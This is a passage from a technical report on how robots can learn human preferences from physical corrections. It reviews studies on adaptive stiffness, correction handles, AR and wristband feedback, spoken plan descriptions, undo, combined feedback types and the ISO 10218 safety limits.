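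The robot's stiffness can change during a task. Losey and colleagues mention an earlier controller that became softer when the person pushed harder. *Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human–Robot Collaboration* (Otake, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) instead made the robot softer when its predictions of what the person would do were uncertain. A person and a robot arm pressed on opposite sides of a lightweight box, lifted it together and carried it in one of four directions, which the person indicated by pushing. A neural network used a camera image and estimates of the external torque on the joints to propose ten movements for the next 3.3 seconds. The robot softened its joints when the proposals differed and stiffened its joints when the proposals were similar.

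The adaptive robot succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 for the same network with a fixed, medium stiffness. A third robot, which used a different network that proposed only one movement, succeeded in 41 of 60. The gap between the first two could be due to chance (p is about 0.07 if the trials are independent). The adaptive robot could also become softer or stiffer than the fixed one, and this wider range may explain part of its advantage. The first author was the only human partner for both the training data and the tests.

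Softening under uncertainty could suit a robot that learns preferences, because an unsure robot has no firm plan for the person to feel. The robot would have to account for its changing stiffness, though. Otherwise, it would interpret moving the cup by 5 centimetres as a weaker preference wherever the arm was soft.

In *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, Cao and Tang (2026) designed a controller that gives way briefly to a steady push, then cancels it and returns to its path. In a simulation with a repeated 15-newton push, estimating and cancelling the load reduced the remaining error from 2.73 millimetres to 0.033. On a real arm, they tested the controller with a hanging 1.5-kilogram weight, which pulls with about the same force. The controller has no force sensor and treats a hand and a weight alike. Cao and Tang note that when a person guides a robot by hand, the displacement may be the command,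 so cancelling it would be a mistake.

### Recording where the person moves the robot

A robot could avoid many of the errors people make in applying force by recording where they move it instead of how hard they push. People returned a handle to a position about equally well regardless of the force opposing them, and in the shape-placing study their release points nearly identified the right hole.

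Some earlier robots used positions in this way. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes one that let people move selected points along its path and then passed through the corrected points the next time it did the task. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, does something similar while the robot is moving. MOMO tracks the energy a person puts into each direction of movement and converts it into an "intention index" between 0 and 1, which it uses to adjust the arm's stiffness in that direction. When the index passes a threshold, the robot adds a via-point, a position its path must pass through.

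Tracking the energy in each direction separately could filter out some accidental pulls. The energy stored in a spring is $F^2/2k$, where $F$ is the force and $k$ the stiffness. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre in both directions, pressing a cup down with 10 newtons stores 0.25 joules, while accidentally pulling it sideways with 3 newtons stores about 0.02. The pull has 30% of the force but only 9% of the energy, so a robot with a threshold between the two energies would record the new height and ignore the pull. Someone who pushed three or four times as hard could exceed the threshold in both directions.

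A via-point changes only the nearby part of the path, which *MOMO* treats as an advantage. But someone who wants a cup carried low all the way would need several via-points, and these would not teach the robot to carry it low over a second table.

A robot can also learn preference weights from positions. Losey and colleagues note that their update rule matches coactive learning if the intended trajectory is the planned path with a single corrected point. The strength and duration of the push would then affect learning only by changing where the cup ended up. The robot should record the position just before the person lets go, because the spring pulls the arm back afterwards. It would still learn from an accidental tilt, and from someone who gave up pushing a stiff arm before the cup was low enough.

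### A handle for correcting a moving robot

Xu and colleagues designed a handle that leaves the robot's policy running during a correction. It is meant to prevent jolts and corrections that are larger than necessary. The controller has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a 10-newton push moves the gripper only about 1 centimetre.

The researchers compared this with take-over correction, in which the robot's own commands stop and its stiffness drops to zero as soon as the person intervenes. They collected 50 episodes with each method, trained policies on them, and tested each policy 20 times per task.

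| Policy | Standing books up | Fitting a belt over pulleys |
|---|---|---|
| Before any corrections | 40% | 20% |
| Trained on take-over corrections | 55% | 40% |
| Trained on handle corrections | 100% | 70% |
| Best policy without force data | 55% | 50% |

Policies trained on take-over corrections sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling the belt forcefully above the large pulley. The handle's advantage is convincing for the books (20 successes against 11) but could be due to chance for the belt (14 against 8). These results are for the trained policies, and the researchers did not measure whether the handle made people's pushes more accurate.

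The experiments also showed that it helps to mark when a correction starts. Training worked best when the researchers sampled the moments just after the start four times as often as the rest. Also sampling the moments just before the start more often made the policy worse, because the robot was already going wrong by then.

Retraining the policy after every ten new episodes made it unstable, and the person had to make larger and larger corrections. The final policy failed every time, whereas a policy trained once on all 50 episodes always succeeded. The policy was a neural network rather than a set of preference weights, but the result shows that a robot's learning can affect the next correction it receives.

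### Showing what the robot has inferred

A person who can't see what a robot has inferred may keep pushing after it has correctly inferred their intent. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, tested two ways of communicating the robot's inferences. An augmented-reality headset displayed the robot's possible paths, with likely ones in bright orange and unlikely ones transparent. A wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed help, and the vibration pattern suggested which way to guide it.

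The robot decided when to ask by calculating

$C(s) = \sum_{g} b(g)\left(Q_g(s, a_g) - Q_g(s, a_r)\right)$

where $b(g)$ is the probability the robot gives to goal $g$, $a_g$ is the best action for that goal, and $a_r$ is the action the robot is about to take. $Q_g$ scores an action by how close it brings the gripper to the goal. $C$ is large when the robot's next action would be poor for goals that are still likely.

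Suppose a cup could belong on either of two shelves 40 centimetres apart, and the robot is heading for the point midway between them. By this measure, the penalty for carrying straight on is about six times as large when the gripper is 10 centimetres from the shelves as when it is a metre away. The robot can therefore leave the person alone at first and prompt them as it gets close. For physical corrections, such a prompt might reduce both late and missed interventions.

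Ten people used a joystick to guide a real robot arm while playing a computer game that required them to look away from the robot. The headset alone did not significantly reduce the time they spent guiding the robot compared with an ordinary screen or the wristband. They spent the least time guiding it when they had both the headset and the wristband. They also scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, because they could stop watching the robot until it required their input.

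The combination also gave the highest "teaching efficiency", which the researchers calculated by dividing the robot's final confidence in the right goal by the time spent guiding it. A shorter time therefore raises the score even if the robot learns nothing more. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen and the wristband might work about as well.

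A robot can also describe its planned movement aloud, which does not require a headset. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) draws the planned path on a camera image, with colours for speed and force, and uses language models to turn the image into short spoken statements. Sixteen people each took part in 18 trials in which a robot fed them or simulated bathing or shaving them. They rated their understanding of what the robot was about to do significantly higher with CoRI than with no speech or with a scripted sentence naming the body part the robot was approaching.

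CoRI announces what the robot is about to do, not what the robot has learned from a correction. It also works only with movements planned in advance, partly because the language models take time to respond. A delay after a push could encourage the person to push again before they know what the first push did.

When a robot learns preference weights, most people would understand a preview of its new path more easily than the weights. But a preview of the current task can fail to show a mistake that appears only in another task, such as taking the wrong route around the pillar. The robot could also show how it would now behave in one or two other settings, so that the person could object before it reached them.

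### Confirmation and undo

Once someone sees that the robot has misunderstood them, an undo button may work better than pushing back. In the earlier example, a downward press that was 15 degrees off course also added an unwanted 0.052 to the weight for being near the person. If the person changes their mind and pushes up equally hard, but again pulls the cup slightly towards themselves, the table weight returns to zero but the unwanted weight doubles to 0.104, whereas an undo button would return both to zero.

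Undoing a correction is simple for the robot if it stores its weights beforehand. It must also detect where each correction begins and ends, because a one-second push can involve many updates. Xu and colleagues' key would mark both points clearly. The person would still have to notice the mistake, and undoing a partly correct push would also discard the useful part.

Asking people to confirm each correction demands more of them. If checking a preview and answering takes three seconds, doing so after each of five pushes would take up all of a 15-second movement. The robot could instead follow the new path immediately and ask later whether to remember the change for other tasks. Neither Mullen and colleagues nor the CoRI study tested confirmation or undo, so it remains unclear how either affects people's corrections.

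### Showing people their own force

Laboratory evidence suggests that a live force display doesn't reliably make people steadier. In the finger-force experiments, it made older adults less steady and had little effect on young adults.

A display seems more useful against bias and drift. It can reveal drift that people don't feel, and in the study by Edraki and colleagues, people learned from a red cursor to exert less unwanted force on a moving robot. Because people tend to chase a continuously moving line, a warning that appears only above a limit may be better.

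None of these experiments measured how much attention the display took. The nearest evidence comes from Mullen and colleagues' game, in which people scored lower with a screen display than with the wristband, even though the display was on the same screen as the game. That display showed the robot's inferred goals, not force, but a person watching a force reading would also have less time to watch the cup, and people usually care about the cup's height rather than how much force they use to change it.

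### Rest breaks and limits on repeated pushing

Most people who make only occasional, light corrections probably do not need regular rest breaks. People with weak arms may tire if they have to push for long stretches, so a robot should not require anyone to hold it in place for a whole movement.

Brief contacts, like those the planner by Song and colleagues relies on, take less effort from the person but make the strength and direction of each push more important. Their software caps the force it can attribute to a person, to limit the harm from extreme readings. A similar cap on how much one push could change the weights would reduce the effect of a hard knock, but a person with a strong preference might then have to push more often.

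If a person is still pushing just as hard after four or five attempts, the robot is probably misunderstanding them or lacks a feature they care about. In the earlier model of people who push until the motion looks right, even someone whose pushes are always too hard and off course removes almost all of the error within three pushes. The robot could slow down and ask what the person wants instead of applying the same update again. This rule is untested, and someone who pushes very gently might trigger it by mistake.

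### Adding demonstrations, comparisons and edits

A second kind of input can resolve ambiguities that more pushes can't. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that different inputs carry different information. Guiding the robot through a whole task shows its general shape, a push refines one part of the motion, and ranking several attempts shows which is best. If the robot already has a list of features, it can combine the three as

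$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{Q}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, P(\mathcal{C} \mid \theta)\, P(\mathcal{Q} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$

where $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ are the demonstrations, corrections and rankings, and $\theta$ is the set of preference weights.

Suppose a person has pushed a robot away from both a laptop and a table, and the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting it to avoid only the laptop and wanting it to avoid both. Another identical push would not change those probabilities. The robot could instead show the person two paths, one of which crosses the table. If people pick the path they prefer 90% of the time, picking the one that crosses the table raises the probability of "only the laptop" to 90%. A second, independent answer of the same kind raises it to about 99%. These answers do not depend on how hard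 or in which direction the person pushes.

Mehta and Losey developed a version that doesn't need a list of features. It trains several neural networks to score a person's input above slightly altered copies of it. The robot can also have the person rank movements, choosing those whose ranking would most reduce its uncertainty. In a user study, participants preferred this method to others that combined several kinds of feedback, and the robot's paths came closer to what they intended. But a consistent error could still mislead it. If someone always presses a cup 5 centimetres too low, an altered copy that runs 5 centimetres higher is better, yet the networks learn to score it lower.

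Some preferences involve objects that the person can't indicate by pushing the robot. With the scene edits that Ngui and colleagues tested in October 2026, the person can express these preferences by moving an object until the robot's original movement becomes acceptable. Their most consistent model uses the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving a laptop 20 centimetres to the left changes this position in the same way as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right.

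That model was the only one to learn consistently from both robot corrections and scene edits when the preference was just to avoid a laptop. Models that inferred the relations between objects marked too wide an area around the laptop as undesirable. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. An earlier method learned the same preference for open and closed cups because it had no information about the objects' attributes, while the new models could partly distinguish the two.

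The researchers trained each model five times for each amount of data, and they produced all the data themselves. An ordinary user might move the laptop further than necessary, and the robot would then identify the right object but stay too far from it.

### What safety standards allow

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allows people to touch a working robot under certain conditions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition recognises three kinds of collaboration. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can monitor its speed and distance from people, or the robot can limit the power and force of any contact. Robots that limit power and force usually work without safety fences.

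The standard distinguishes between contact that traps a body part and contact that pushes one that is free to move away. It sets force limits, which usually matter for broad or padded surfaces, and pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges. Every robot application must also have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. Even at that speed, a gripper travels 12.5 centimetres in the half second a person might need to react.

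These limits are meant to prevent injury. A person's intended 10-newton push poses little danger in itself, but the robot's response can be more dangerous. If a hand gets trapped and the planned path runs 10 centimetres beyond it, a robot with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre would press with up to 100 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 200 would press with up to 20. A robot that learns to carry things low may also move closer to a table, where it could trap a hand, so its safety assessment needs to cover the paths it might learn as well as its original one.

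The European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers that follow it can presume that their robots meet the legal safety requirements it covers. But it does not cover all the assistance and housework robots in this report's examples. Its second part, published by ISO (2025), excludes medical uses, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments. The European version, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), also excludes settings where the public or non-working adults have access. The standard can therefore cover a factory robot that learns from pushes, but generally not one that carries coffee to someone at home.

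### Matching designs to errors

| Source of error | Design | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation or bias in the strength of a push | Record the position instead of the force | Release points nearly identified the goal in a study of 120 people | People may let go too early, and one position does not explain their preference |
| Small accidental pulls in another direction | A separate energy threshold for each direction, as in *MOMO* | Supported here only by a calculation | A hard push can exceed several thresholds |
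| Robot resisting while its partner's intention is unclear | Adaptive stiffness | 57 of 60 successes against 50 with fixed stiffness (Otake and colleagues) | One author was the only human partner |
| Jolts when a person takes control | A handle that leaves the robot's policy running | Success rates 45 and 30 points above take-over corrections (Xu and colleagues) | No measurement of the pushes themselves |
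| Late, missed or needless corrections | Headset display and wristband prompts | Less time spent guiding the robot, with 10 people (Mullen and colleagues) | Tested with a joystick and a fixed list of goals |
| Misunderstanding the robot's next movement | Spoken description of the plan | Higher ratings of understanding from 16 people (*CoRI*) | Does not explain what the robot learned |
| Errors added while repairing a mistake | Undo button | Supported here only by a calculation | The person must notice the mistake |
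| Unwanted force while moving with the robot | Warning above a force limit | Less unwanted force after three days of practice (Edraki and colleagues) | May distract people from the task |
| Fatigue and drift | Brief contacts and rests between efforts | Laboratory studies of muscle force | Untested in long sessions of robot correction |
| Several preferences that explain the same push | Demonstrations and rankings | Paths closer to users' intentions (Mehta and Losey) | Takes extra time, and consistent errors can remain |
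| Uncertainty about which object matters | Edits to a virtual scene | One model separated a laptop from a nearby cup (Ngui and colleagues) | No test with ordinary users |
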